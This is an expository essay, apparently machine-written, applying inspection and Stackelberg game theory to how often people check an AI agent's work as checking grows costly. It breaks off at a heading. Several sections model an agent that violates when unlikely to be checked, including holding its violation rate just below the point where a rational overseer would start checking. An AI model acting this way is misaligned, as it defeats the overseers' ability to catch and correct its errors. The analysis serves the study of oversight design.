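# How often people check an AI agent's actions as checking becomes more expensive

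## What is an overseer deciding when a check costs something?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. The person overseeing an agent often has to decide, many times a day, whether to accept its result or spend time finding out what it did. The question of how often people check, and how that changes as checking becomes more expensive, is older than AI agents. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace it to the arms control of the 1960s, when mathematicians asked how a state should use a limited number of inspections to see whether another state was keeping a treaty. Researchers later applied the same models to tax returns, company audits and environmental rules.

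For example, a coding agent might finish a change to a piece of software and submit it as a pull request, the usual way to ask a project to take in new code. The developer in charge can accept the change unread, reject it unread, or read it and then decide. Since the agent has already finished, reading the code only tells her what it is and does not alter it.

People often seem to skip the reading. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though people may have looked at some of these without leaving a record. In projects that received code from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' work went without review, compared with 35% of the humans'. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that practitioners worry about a growing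 gap between the effort of generating a contribution and the effort of reviewing it.

### When a check pays

The inspection cost, c, is the time, effort or money the developer spends on one check. She gains a benefit B from accepting a good action, suffers harm D from accepting a bad one, and gets zero from rejecting either. The violation rate, q, is the probability that the agent's action is one she would have rejected had she seen it. The term "violation" comes from arms control, and here it includes accidental bugs as well as sabotage. The check rate, p, is the probability that she checks a given action.

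For now, suppose that a check always reveals whether the action is good. Her three options then look like this:

| | Good action (probability 1−q) | Bad action (probability q) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unread | B | −D | (1−q)B − qD |
| Reject unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then decide | B − c | −c | (1−q)B − c |

Checking and accepting unread both collect B whenever the action is good. They differ in what they lose: c every time, or D with probability q. So checking beats accepting unread when qD > c. Compared with rejecting unread, a check rescues the good actions that would otherwise have gone in the bin, and it wins when (1−q)B > c. A check is the best of the three options only when both conditions hold:

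c/D < q < 1 − c/B

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same rule for readers of research papers, who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. Under this rule, they verify a paper if its author has a middling reputation, ignore it if the reputation is lower and trust it if the reputation is higher.

Suppose a good change saves the developer 40 minutes of work and a bad one takes her 10 minutes to undo, so B = 40 and D = 10. If reading a change takes 2 minutes, a check is worthwhile for any violation rate q between 0.2 and 0.95. If reading takes 5 minutes, the range shrinks to 0.5–0.875. At 8 minutes it shrinks to the single point q = 0.8, and beyond that no violation rate makes a check worthwhile. In general, the range shrinks to a point when the reading time c equals BD/(B+D).

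The closing point is also the maximum value of a check. A check's value, before subtracting its cost, is how much it improves on the better of the two unread options. When q is below B/(B+D), which is 0.8 in the example, the better unread option is to accept, and the check is worth qD. Above that point, it is to reject, and the check is worth (1−q)B. The value therefore rises from zero at q = 0 to 8 minutes at q = 0.8, then falls back to zero at q = 1, because a check is only useful to an overseer who is uncertain.

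In the example, a developer would sometimes accept unread a change that is more likely bad than good, because a bad change does so little harm. If a bad change lost the developer 360 minutes, the two unread options would be equally good at q = 0.1, where a check would be worth 36 minutes. A two-minute read would then be worthwhile at violation rates of about 0.6% and above.

For a single kind of action with a fixed, known q, p stays at 1 as c rises until c passes a threshold, then drops to 0. At q = 0.3, the developer reads every change until reading takes three minutes, and after that she accepts every change unread. At q = 0.9, the threshold is four minutes, and after that she rejects every change unread. Whether she ends up accepting or rejecting everything depends on how much she distrusted the agent to begin with.

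Checking declines gradually only if q or D varies. Real overseers do face such variation, and some evidence suggests that they respond to it. Among projects that merge pull requests without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 69% of agents' changes to tests went through unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes, a pattern that suggests triage by perceived risk. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, assumes similar behaviour. Its simulated users accept, verify or discard each item, with far higher stakes for medicine than for casual explanations, and they accept everything when the stakes are zero. This matches the rule above, since when D = 0 checking an item is never better than accepting it unread.

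The cost c can also be an opportunity cost. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention, and checking a paper costs them whatever they could have gained by using that attention elsewhere. When the cost of writing falls, more papers compete for the same readers, so the opportunity cost of verifying each paper rises even though verifying it takes no longer. As the cost of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that readers verify, and they rely on the author's reputation alone. Agents' pull requests plausibly compete for developers' attention in the same way. But Kuhle's result is theoretical, and in the model each author's reliability stays the same however often readers check.

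In Kuhle's model, a check catches a bad item only with some probability, and the range of probabilities where checking is worthwhile still narrows from both ends as c rises. If the developer's reading catches half of the bad changes, the range at c = 2 shrinks from 0.2–0.95 to about 0.4–0.84, and it disappears at a cost of 4 minutes instead of 8.

### When the agent's behaviour depends on the checking

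So far q has been a fixed property of the agent, like the failure rate of a light bulb. Suppose instead that the agent considers whether anyone will check when it chooses what to do. Then p and q depend on each other, and the decision problem becomes a game. Most laboratory experiments on such games have put humans in both roles, and most experiments on people checking AI have used a system that does not act strategically, so evidence from one setting may not apply to the other.

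The simplest version is an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply or violate and the other chooses whether to pay for a check. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give an example. If the inspected side complies, the inspector loses 1 by inspecting and finds nothing, so she stops. Without inspections, the other side gains 2 by violating and 0 by complying, so it violates. The inspector then loses 2 if she doesn't inspect and gains 1 if she does, so she inspects. The violator loses 1 when caught, so it goes back to complying and the cycle repeats.

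A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. None of the four combinations in this example is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. An equilibrium exists if the players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their actions with set probabilities. The inspector then checks some of the time and the other side violates some of the time, at rates where neither would gain by switching.

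That game is simultaneous, meaning that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. In what economists call a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower learns what it is and picks the best reply. The leader chooses its strategy with that reply in mind. The name comes from von Stackelberg's sequential version of an earlier model in which competing firms set their quantities simultaneously (von Stengel, 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

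The type of commitment the leader makes matters a lot. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) distinguishes committing to one action from committing to a mixture of actions. A follower who faces a mixture knows the probability of each action but not which one the leader will take this time.

### Three arrangements that share a name

Papers use the terms "Stackelberg" and "inspection" for at least three situations that an overseer of an AI agent might be in, and results for one situation do not necessarily apply to the others.

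Inspection theorists usually assume that the overseer leads, meaning that she announces a check rate p and sticks to it. The agent then chooses its behaviour knowing p but not whether she will check this particular action. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives a software example, in which an organisation commits to inspecting a random 10% of the code modules that have passed an initial evaluation.

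An overseer who announces how often she will check may find it hard to stick to that rate. If the agent behaves, every check finds nothing, and an overseer who looks only at the change in front of her would rather skip it. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector use a "roulette wheel", or some other randomising device, whose probability the other side can verify. If an overseer cannot commit in this way, one remedy is to give the monitoring to a supervisor with a separate reward, though the supervisor and the agent may then collude. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) takes this remedy from earlier work on auditing.

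The agent can also be the leader. Suppose it has a settled policy and the overseer knows the policy's violation rate q, but not whether today's action is a violation. As the follower, her best reply is to check if q lies between c/D and 1 − c/B, the same rule as in the developer's problem. One reason inspection theory seldom treats the inspected party as the leader, according to von Stengel, is that a party with a legal duty to comply cannot openly declare that it will violate. But an AI agent would not have to declare anything. Once its makers have fixed the model, other people can estimate q from its record on similar tasks, provided it behaves the same way when nobody is keeping a record.

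The developer's pull request fits neither description very well, because the agent has already fixed a single action, which she sees only if she goes to the trouble of checking it. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) analyses this kind of timing for two rivals competing for a prize. The second mover can pay a small fee to see how much effort the first mover put in. If the second mover can work out that effort in advance, paying even a tiny fee to see it is a waste. This is the same result as for the value of a check under certainty, except that the certainty here comes from reasoning about the other player.

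An action that nobody looks at cannot influence anyone, so moving first gives no advantage. Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) had already separated two assumptions in models of commitment, that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. A finished pull request satisfies only the first assumption.

The arrangements can overlap. A company may require developers to audit one in ten changes, and those developers may also know the agent's track record and receive each change finished but unread. But a theorem about an announced check rate is of little help in understanding a developer who has announced nothing and is deciding whether to open the file.

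### What "bounded rationality" means here

The reasoning so far assumes that the overseer always picks the best option, even when it is only slightly better than the others. Models of bounded rationality drop that assumption. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' main model, people do not maximise anything; they occasionally look at others and copy whoever seems to be doing better. In a milder version, which matters most for the cost of checking, people favour the better option more strongly when they have more to gain from it, but they sometimes choose a worse one. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) models followers this way, using a single number for how closely their choices track payoffs. As that number grows without limit, the follower's behaviour approaches the perfect best reply. Quantal response equilibrium extends the idea to games in which each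 player also allows for the other's errors.

Here, a boundedly rational developer is more likely to make the better choice when the difference between the options is larger. The term doesn't imply laziness or poor information. In the earlier example with B = 40, D = 10 and a two-minute read, checking beats accepting unread by half a minute at q = 0.25, and beats both unread options by six minutes at q = 0.8. A fully rational developer checks every time in both cases. A boundedly rational one might check about half the time in the first case and would nearly always check in the second. If the read takes 9 minutes at q = 0.8, checking loses a minute on average, so the fully rational developer never reads the change, while the boundedly rational one still reads it some of the time.

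## How often would a fully rational overseer check?

Solving the inspection game gives both the developer's check rate and the agent's violation rate. The developer either accepts a change unread or checks it, and she rejects any violation she finds. We leave out her option of rejecting changes unread until the game is solved. The agent gets zero if it complies, gains g if it commits a violation and she doesn't check, and loses f if she does. For a model trained on rewards, g might be the extra reward from a shortcut and f the reward it loses when caught.

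Each cell below gives the developer's payoff and then the agent's:

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unread | B, 0 | −D, g |
| Check | B − c, 0 | −c, −f |

As long as c is smaller than D, one side would do better by switching in every cell of this table, as in the example from Kolokoltsov and colleagues, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

### Finding the two rates

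A player who strictly prefers one option will always choose it, so if both players are mixing, each must be indifferent between their two options.

The agent's indifference determines the developer's check rate. If she checks with probability p, a violation gains the agent g with probability 1 − p and loses it f with probability p. Compliance earns zero. The two are equal when

(1 − p)g − pf = 0, which gives p* = g/(g + f)

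The developer's indifference determines the agent's violation rate. Accepting unread and checking are equally good for her when

(1 − q)B − qD = (1 − q)B − c, which gives q* = c/D

The benefit B cancels because she collects it from good changes whether or not she reads them.

Suppose that D = 10, g = 1 and f = 3. The developer then checks 25% of changes. At that rate, the agent gains 1 from a violation three times in four and loses 3 one time in four, so on average it gains nothing. The agent violates 10% of the time when c = 1, 40% when c = 4 and 80% when c = 8, while the check rate stays at 25%. Once c exceeds 10, a check costs more than the harm from a violation, so the developer never checks and the agent always violates.

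Kolokoltsov and colleagues also allow for checks that miss some violations. If reading a change catches a violation only half the time, the developer has to read 50% of changes to keep the agent indifferent. Each read is also worth half as much to her, so the violation rate doubles, to 20% at c = 1. If reading catches less than a quarter of violations, it doesn't deter the agent at these payoffs, because the agent would gain from violating even if she read every change.

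If the developer can also reject changes unread, the equilibrium holds only while the agent's work is worth accepting unread, which requires q* to be at most B/(B + D). With B = 40, as in the earlier example, this is true up to c = 8. Above that, she would rather reject unread changes than accept them.

### Why her own cost changes only the agent's behaviour

A fully rational developer whose checks become eight times as expensive would go on checking just as often, because the check rate that keeps the agent indifferent depends only on g and f, which haven't changed. Suppose the cost of a check, c, rises from 1 to 4 while the agent is still violating 10% of the time. A check then prevents an expected harm of only 1, so the developer has reason to stop. But if she does, the agent has more reason to violate, and checks become worth their new cost only when the violation rate reaches 40%.

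The same reasoning applies when the cost of checking falls. If a new tool cuts the cost of reading a change from 4 to 1, violations fall from 40% to 10%, but the developer reads no more often than before. Anyone who judged the tool by how often she reads would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

A weakness of this argument is that at q = c/D the developer does equally well at any check rate, so her own payoffs give her no direct reason to choose 25%. That is just the rate at which the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. Laboratory experiments with human inspectors have tested whether people check at the predicted rate.

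### Larger penalties, less checking

If the penalty f triples from 3 to 9, the developer's check rate p* falls from 25% to 10%, but the agent's violation rate q* stays at c/D.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew this conclusion about criminals and the police. He was arguing against the standard economic analysis of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968. According to Spengler's paper on inspection and corruption, Becker's analysis implies that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with minimal effort at detection. Tsebelis objected that the police respond to incentives too. If a harsher penalty made crime rarer, the police would have less reason to patrol, so they would patrol less and crime would rise again.

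Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, had already called the mistake he saw in the standard approach the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is a problem in decision theory, because the decision doesn't affect whether it rains. But a driver deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling faces a rational opponent. The fallacy is to treat the police like the weather, as if the driver were a castaway with only nature to deal with.

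His policy advice was to change the police's payoffs instead. The equivalent for the developer is to make checks cheaper or have her bear more of the harm. If half the damage from a bad change falls on users and she ignores that half, her D is 5 instead of 10, and the agent violates twice as often.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) gave the main reply in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*. The general claim, which they called the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition, is that changing one player's payoffs in a mixed equilibrium affects only the other player's behaviour. They argued that this holds much less widely than it appears to. It fails when the policy-maker moves first, and even in a simultaneous game it holds only if the available policies are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough.

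Both limits on the simultaneous game matter for the cost of checking. A rise in c from 8 to 11 is large in the relevant sense, because it takes the developer from checking 25% of changes to checking none. Her policies are discrete only if her only options are to read a change or not, but often she can skim it, read it closely, or read it closely and run it.

*Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) models choices of that kind. An offender decides how much to violate, and an enforcer decides how intensively to investigate, at a cost that rises faster and faster as the probability of detection increases. The enforcer investigates more intensively when violations are larger, and the offender violates less when investigation is more intensive. If investigating becomes more expensive, the enforcer wants to do less of it at every level of violation, so when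 the two sides move simultaneously, they settle on less investigation and more violation. In this game, the enforcer's own cost does reduce checking, even though both players are fully rational. The flat 25% therefore applies better to a developer deciding whether to open the file than to one deciding how carefully to read it.

The paradox also depends on who benefits from the penalty. In the general version of Kolokoltsov and colleagues' game, the inspector keeps the fine. The developer could likewise gain from each violation she caught if, say, it gave her evidence she could use to improve the agent. If that gain equaled f, checking a violation would be worth D + f to her, and the violation rate would be c/(D + f). At c = 1, raising f from 3 to 9 would then cut violations from 7.7% to 5.3%.

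Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered his critics with two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, penalties still changed police behaviour but not crime. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke down the payoffs in Tsebelis's game, rebuilt them from empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. So the paradox follows from a particular set of payoffs, and the disagreement is about how often real payoffs look like that.

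### When the overseer commits to a check rate

Suppose now that the developer leads, announcing a check rate and sticking to it.

At an announced checking rate of 24%, the agent always violates because it gains an average of 0.76 × 1 − 0.24 × 3 = 0.04 per violation. It never violates at 26%, where it would lose an average of 0.04. Any rate above 25% deters every violation, and checks cost money, so the developer wants a rate just above 25%.

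Von Stengel traces this argument to Michael Maschler's 1966 work on inspection. At exactly 25%, the agent is indifferent about complying. Maschler assumed that it would comply, and he pointed out that an inspector who doubted this could check slightly more often and do almost as well. Von Stengel uses this second point to prove that the agent must comply at 25% in equilibrium. If it didn't, the inspector could improve on any announced rate above 25% by moving it a little closer to 25%, so she would have no best choice.

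Counting only harm and the cost of checks, commitment cuts the developer's average loss per change from c to 0.25c, or from 4 to 1 at c = 4. Without commitment, she loses c on average whether or not she checks, because a check costs c and accepting a change unread causes average harm of qD, which equals c in equilibrium. With commitment, she checks a quarter of the changes and suffers no harm. She also collects B on every change, whereas 40% of the changes were bad without commitment. The agent earns zero on average either way.

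The developer checks at almost the same rate in both games, but the agent violates 40% of the time when she hasn't committed to a rate in advance and never when she has. This is because, without a commitment, she keeps checking only if there are enough violations to find.

Commitment also keeps checking worthwhile at much higher costs. Von Stengel's proposition covers only cases where a check pays against a certain violation, which here means c < D, but the rest is easy to work out. When c is above 10, an announced rate below 25% is money wasted. The agent violates every time anyway, and each check costs more than the harm it prevents. The developer should therefore either check just over 25% of changes, at a cost of 0.25c per change, or never check and lose 10 per change. Checking is cheaper when

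0.25c < 10, or c < 40

In general, the cutoff is D/p*, or D(g + f)/g. At c = 20, a check costs twice the harm a violation could do, and the developer's checks never find anything. She is still better off checking, because it costs her 5 per change on average and saves her 10. The cutoff is higher if she also values the agent's good work. With B = 40 and the option of rejecting everything unread, she compares B − 0.25c with zero, so committed checking is worthwhile up to c = 160.

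If we again count only harm and checks, the value of commitment is 0.75c when c is below 10. It peaks at 7.5 when c = 10, where an uncommitted developer stops checking, then falls to zero at c = 40.

When the overseer commits to an announced checking rate, larger penalties reduce violations, as Becker expected. With a penalty of f = 9, a rate just over 10% deters every violation, and committing to it is worthwhile up to c = 100. At c = 60, raising the penalty from 3 to 9 takes the agent from always violating to never violating. This is Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's first exception, in which the policy-maker moves first.

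An announced rate is harder to sustain when the number of checks is limited and the agent can count them. Von Stengel's main model covers this case. Suppose that the developer has one check for two changes, and that the penalty is again three times the gain. She should announce a 20% chance of checking the first change, and save the check for the second if she doesn't use it. The agent complies on the first change, and complies on the second only if she still has the check. Whatever the numbers, the agent complies as long as any checks remain and violates once they run out.

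*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the leadership argument to inspections that can raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who discloses her procedures in advance again gets legal behaviour in return. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) lets the inspector lead in the game that Tsebelis had used. An inspector may not even need a formal commitment. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010), a single patient inspector faces a population of short-sighted, boundedly rational would-be offenders. By taking account of how her inspections today affect later violations, she earns as much as if she could commit to an inspection rate. A developer who works with the same agent for years might be in a similar position, if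 the agent, or whoever trains it, responds to how often she has checked in the past.

### When the agent commits to a violation rate

Now suppose the agent moves first, with a fixed violation rate q that the developer knows from its record. If we again ignore the option of rejecting an action without checking it, she checks only when q is above c/D.

At c = 4, an agent that violates 39% of the time causes expected harm of 3.9 per change. This is less than the cost of a check, so the developer never checks, and the agent gains 0.39 per change on average. If it violated 41% of the time, she would check every change and it would lose 1.23 per change. The agent's best policy is to violate just under c/D of the time, and a rational developer then never checks it at any cost above zero. As when the overseer commits first, the leader adopts almost exactly its rate from the simultaneous game, and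 the follower, who was indifferent at that rate, now does what suits the leader. The developer still loses about c per change, now entirely through harm, while the agent's average gain rises from zero to nearly gc/D.

The developer can also reject the agent's work without reading it, which limits how high its violation rate q can go. However expensive checks become, an agent that wants its work accepted has to keep q below B/(B + D), which is 80% in the running example. So even when she can't afford checks, the developer can restrain the agent by being willing to stop using it. But this works only while she knows q, and if she never checks, she adds nothing to the record she relies on to estimate it. If an update raised the agent's violation rate from 39% to 60%, she might find out only from the damage.

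Leshem and Tabbach argue that an offender who can't openly declare its plans can still move first by committing a visible, irreversible violation, as when a company spills oil. The enforcer sees the size of the spill and then decides how hard to investigate. In their model, an offender who moves first violates less than one who moves at the same time as the enforcer, because a smaller offence attracts less investigation. This also leaves the enforcer better off.

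Leshem and Tabbach even find cases where the enforcer should prefer to follow. If the sanction is low, committing to an investigation policy deters little, so she does better by waiting to see the violation and fitting her effort to it. She should lead if the cost of extra detection stays low as she does more of it. The developer in the two-option game does better by leading at all costs below 10, since leading costs her 0.25c per change and following costs her about c. The results differ because Leshem and Tabbach's offender can choose a smaller violation, and because their enforcer sees how large it is before she spends anything, whereas the developer sees only an average and must pay to learn about a particular change.

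Suppose that D = 10, g = 1 and f = 3, and that the overseer never rejects an action without reading it. As checking becomes more expensive, the check rate p in each of the three arrangements either stays constant until it drops to zero or is zero throughout.

| Cost of a check (c) | Neither side commits | Overseer commits to p | Agent commits to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 25%, q = 10% | p just over 25%, q = 0 | p = 0, q just under 10% |
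| 4 | p = 25%, q = 40% | p just over 25%, q = 0 | p = 0, q just under 40% |
| 8 | p = 25%, q = 80% | p just over 25%, q = 0 | p = 0, q just under 80% |
| 12 | p = 0, q = 100% | p just over 25%, q = 0 | p = 0, q = 100% |
| 30 | p = 0, q = 100% | p just over 25%, q = 0 | p = 0, q = 100% |
| 45 | p = 0, q = 100% | p = 0, q = 100% | p = 0, q = 100% |

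## What if the agent has already acted and looking is optional?

Committing to a rate helps a leader only if the follower knows the rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that "a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader". A finished pull request falls in between because the developer can observe the action, but only with effort. Economists have studied this situation mainly with pairs of competing firms, starting with a follower who sees the first move without effort but slightly inaccurately.

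### A blurred view of the first move

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, give a small example that works for both blurred and costly observation. Two firms sell the same product. The leader produces either a normal quantity or a large one, and the follower produces either a normal quantity or a small one. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

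| | Follower: normal | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: normal | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, the leader produces the normal quantity, because that earns it more whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also to produce the normal quantity, and both earn 6. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, the leader does better by producing the large quantity. The follower then cuts back to the small quantity, because that earns it 2 instead of 1, and the leader earns 7. The value of commitment, meaning the leader's gain from moving first, is 1.

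Now suppose that the follower sees a report of the leader's choice, and that 1% of reports are wrong. In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Bagwell found that even a slight error removes the leader's advantage. If the leader always produced the large quantity in equilibrium, the follower would treat any report of a normal quantity as a mistake and produce the small quantity regardless. But the leader could then switch to the normal quantity and earn 10, so this can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is the one from the simultaneous game, where both produce the normal quantity.

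The argument fails if the leader varies its choice. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the table above, with 1% of reports wrong, the leader produces the large quantity 99.5% of the time. A report of a normal quantity is then twice as likely to be false as true, so the follower is indifferent between its two replies. The follower responds to such reports with the normal quantity about 76% of the time, just often enough to stop the leader from producing the normal quantity more often. The leader earns 6.98, almost the full 7.

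Theorists disagree about which of these equilibria players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens found that a theory of equilibrium selection picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, compared several processes by which players might learn or evolve toward an equilibrium. Only one always led to the Stackelberg outcome, and players typically ended up at the simultaneous outcome even as the noise vanished. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with more players, small noise always leaves at least one noise-free outcome approximately intact, except for special combinations of payoffs. That outcome is not necessarily the one a theorist would have predicted without noise.

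### Paying to see the first move

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) replaces the noise with a cost of looking. In this costly leader game, the follower sees the leader's move perfectly if it pays c, and otherwise learns nothing. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Várdy found that the leader again loses its whole advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small c is.

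In the pure equilibrium of the firms' game, both firms produce the normal quantity and the follower doesn't check, because it would learn nothing new by checking. The leader has no reason to switch to the large quantity, because the follower wouldn't see the change and would still produce the normal quantity, leaving the leader with 4 instead of 6. The leader can't always produce the large quantity in equilibrium, because the follower would then produce the small quantity without paying to check, and the leader would switch to the normal quantity and earn 10.

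To find the mixed equilibria, let x be the probability that the leader produces the large quantity. The follower has three options:

| Follower's option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Don't check, produce normal | 6 − 5x |
| Don't check, produce small | 4 − 2x |
| Check, then give the best reply | 6 − 4x − c |

Checking is better than producing the normal quantity without checking when x > c, and better than producing the small quantity without checking when x < 1 − c/2. The follower therefore checks when c < x < 1 − c/2, which is the developer's rule, c/D < q < 1 − c/B, with x in place of q, D = 1 and B = 2. This range shrinks to a point when c = BD/(B + D), which is 2/3 here, and at any higher c the follower never checks.

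The leader will randomise only if it is indifferent between its two quantities. How often the follower must check to make the leader indifferent depends on what the follower does when it doesn't check.

Suppose that it stands firm and produces the normal quantity. The large quantity then earns the leader 7 if the follower checks and 4 if it doesn't, while the normal quantity always earns 6. The leader is indifferent when

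7p + 4(1 − p) = 6, which gives p = 2/3

Suppose instead that a follower that doesn't check gives way and produces the small quantity. The large quantity then always earns the leader 7, while the normal quantity earns 6 if the follower checks and 10 if it doesn't. The leader is indifferent when

6p + 10(1 − p) = 7, which gives p = 3/4

The follower's own indifference then determines x. When c is below 2/3, the game therefore has three equilibria:

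| Equilibrium | Leader produces large | Check rate | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | Never | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Stand firm | With probability c | 2/3 | 6 | 6 − 5c |
| Give way | With probability 1 − c/2 | 3/4 | 7 | 2 + c |

In the give-way equilibrium, the leader gets the full Stackelberg payoff, so a small price for checking need not destroy the value of commitment.

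The check rate doesn't depend on c in any of the three. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the give-way equilibrium, the follower still checks 75% of the time, and the leader cuts its use of the large quantity from 95% to 70%. The follower even benefits from the increase. Each check lowers its payoff more, but the leader produces the normal quantity more often, which is much better for the follower. Once c passes 2/3, the check rate drops to zero.

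With three equilibria, however, the check rate could in theory be 0, 67% or 75% at any price below 2/3. If a higher price led more pairs of firms to settle on no checks, the average rate across many pairs would fall gradually as the price rose. This could happen even if every pair stayed in equilibrium and the rate in each equilibrium didn't change with price. So a falling average wouldn't by itself rule out full rationality.

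The stand-firm equilibrium is the least plausible of the three. If the follower checks slightly more than two-thirds of the time, the leader prefers the large quantity, which gives the follower even more reason to check, so a small disturbance grows. In the give-way equilibrium, extra checks also make the leader favour the large quantity, but there the large quantity makes checking less worthwhile. Experiments have since tested whether human players reach an equilibrium with checks or one without.

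### The pull request is the case where unread means accepted

The give-way equilibrium is the same as the equilibrium of an inspection game. A follower that doesn't check acts as if the leader had produced the large quantity, and the leader can exploit this by producing the normal quantity instead. Doing so gains the leader 3 if the follower doesn't check (10 instead of 7) and loses it 1 if the follower does (6 instead of 7). It costs a follower that doesn't check 2 (4 instead of 6). Putting g = 3, f = 1 and D = 2 into the formulas for the inspection game gives

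p = g/(g + f) = 75% and q = c/D = c/2

These are exactly the rates in the give-way equilibrium, with the normal quantity playing the part of the violation.

The inspection game is a costly leader game with one restriction. Várdy's follower can choose any reply without looking, but a developer who doesn't look must accept. The simultaneous game gives the right answer even when the agent has already finished, because the developer learns nothing without looking.

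The firms' game has an equilibrium without checks, but the game between the agent and the developer has none when unread actions are accepted and c is below D. In the firms' game, a leader that expects no checks produces the normal quantity, so the follower has no reason to check. But if the agent expects no checks, it commits a violation, and the developer then wants to check.

If the developer can also reject changes without reading them, an equilibrium without checks is possible again. She may expect bad work and reject all of it, and the agent then has no reason to do good work because she never reads it. If she did read a change, she would find a violation, reject the change anyway, and have wasted c. With the same agent and the same cost of checking, she could end up either checking 25% of changes and accepting the rest, or not using the agent at all.

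### When the leader can choose any amount

The mixed equilibria exist because the leader has two actions that it likes equally well. But many leaders, such as a firm that can produce any quantity, have a whole range of actions to choose from. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) showed that in many standard games of this kind, if there is even a small cost of observing the leader, the payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. They also found that the value of commitment returns if the players are boundedly rational in the sense of quantal response equilibrium.

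Their earlier paper on contests shows how the mixed equilibria disappear. Suppose two rivals, such as lobbying groups competing over a piece of legislation, choose their effort in turn, and the second (the follower) pays with probability p to see the effort of the first (the leader). The leader's expected payoff is a weighted average of what it earns against a rival that reacts to its effort and what it earns against one that doesn't. Morgan and Várdy assume conditions under which each of these payoffs is strictly concave in the leader's effort, meaning that it curves downwards throughout. The average is strictly concave too, so the leader has exactly one best level of effort. The follower can work out that level without looking, so it has no reason to pay and p must be zero.

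The leader would gain from being unpredictable, because the follower would then have a reason to look. But whatever mix of effort levels the leader planned, it would be tempted to switch to the best one, and the follower knows this. Morgan and Várdy get the same result when the rivals choose when to move, and each can see for free whether the other has acted but must pay to learn how much effort it made.

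They reach the opposite conclusion for tournaments, where the follower pays to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself. In the long jump, one of their examples, an athlete sees how far a rival jumped but not how much effort went into it. The distance depends partly on luck, so it is worth knowing even to someone who has correctly predicted the effort. If the cost is small enough, the follower always looks, and the leader keeps its full advantage. The follower would be better off if it could credibly promise not to look.

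Reading code is more like watching the long jump, because the developer sees the change itself, including any accidental bugs. Even an agent with perfectly predictable intentions makes mistakes. Suppose again that D = 10, g = 1 and f = 3, the developer never rejects a change unread, and 10% of changes are bad even when the agent tries to comply. Suppose also that the agent gains or loses as much from an accident as from a deliberate violation.

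When c is below 1, accidental violations alone make checking worthwhile, so the developer reads every change and the agent never violates on purpose. When c is between 1 and 10, accidents alone no longer justify a check. The agent then adds deliberate violations until the total violation rate reaches c/D, and the developer checks 25% of changes, as she did without accidents. When c is above 10, she never checks.

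If the accident rate varied from task to task, the first step would occur at a different checking cost for each task, so the average check rate would decline gradually. Even a fully rational overseer facing a strategic agent can therefore check less as checking becomes more expensive, as long as the agent also makes honest mistakes.

The result for contests also depends on the follower having to observe the leader's effort either perfectly or not at all. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower decide how precise a signal to buy. The game then has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and the leader earns more in it than in an ordinary contest where the follower sees the leader's effort for free. A developer who can either skim a change or read it closely also chooses how precisely to observe it.

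### How much doubt makes a check worthwhile?

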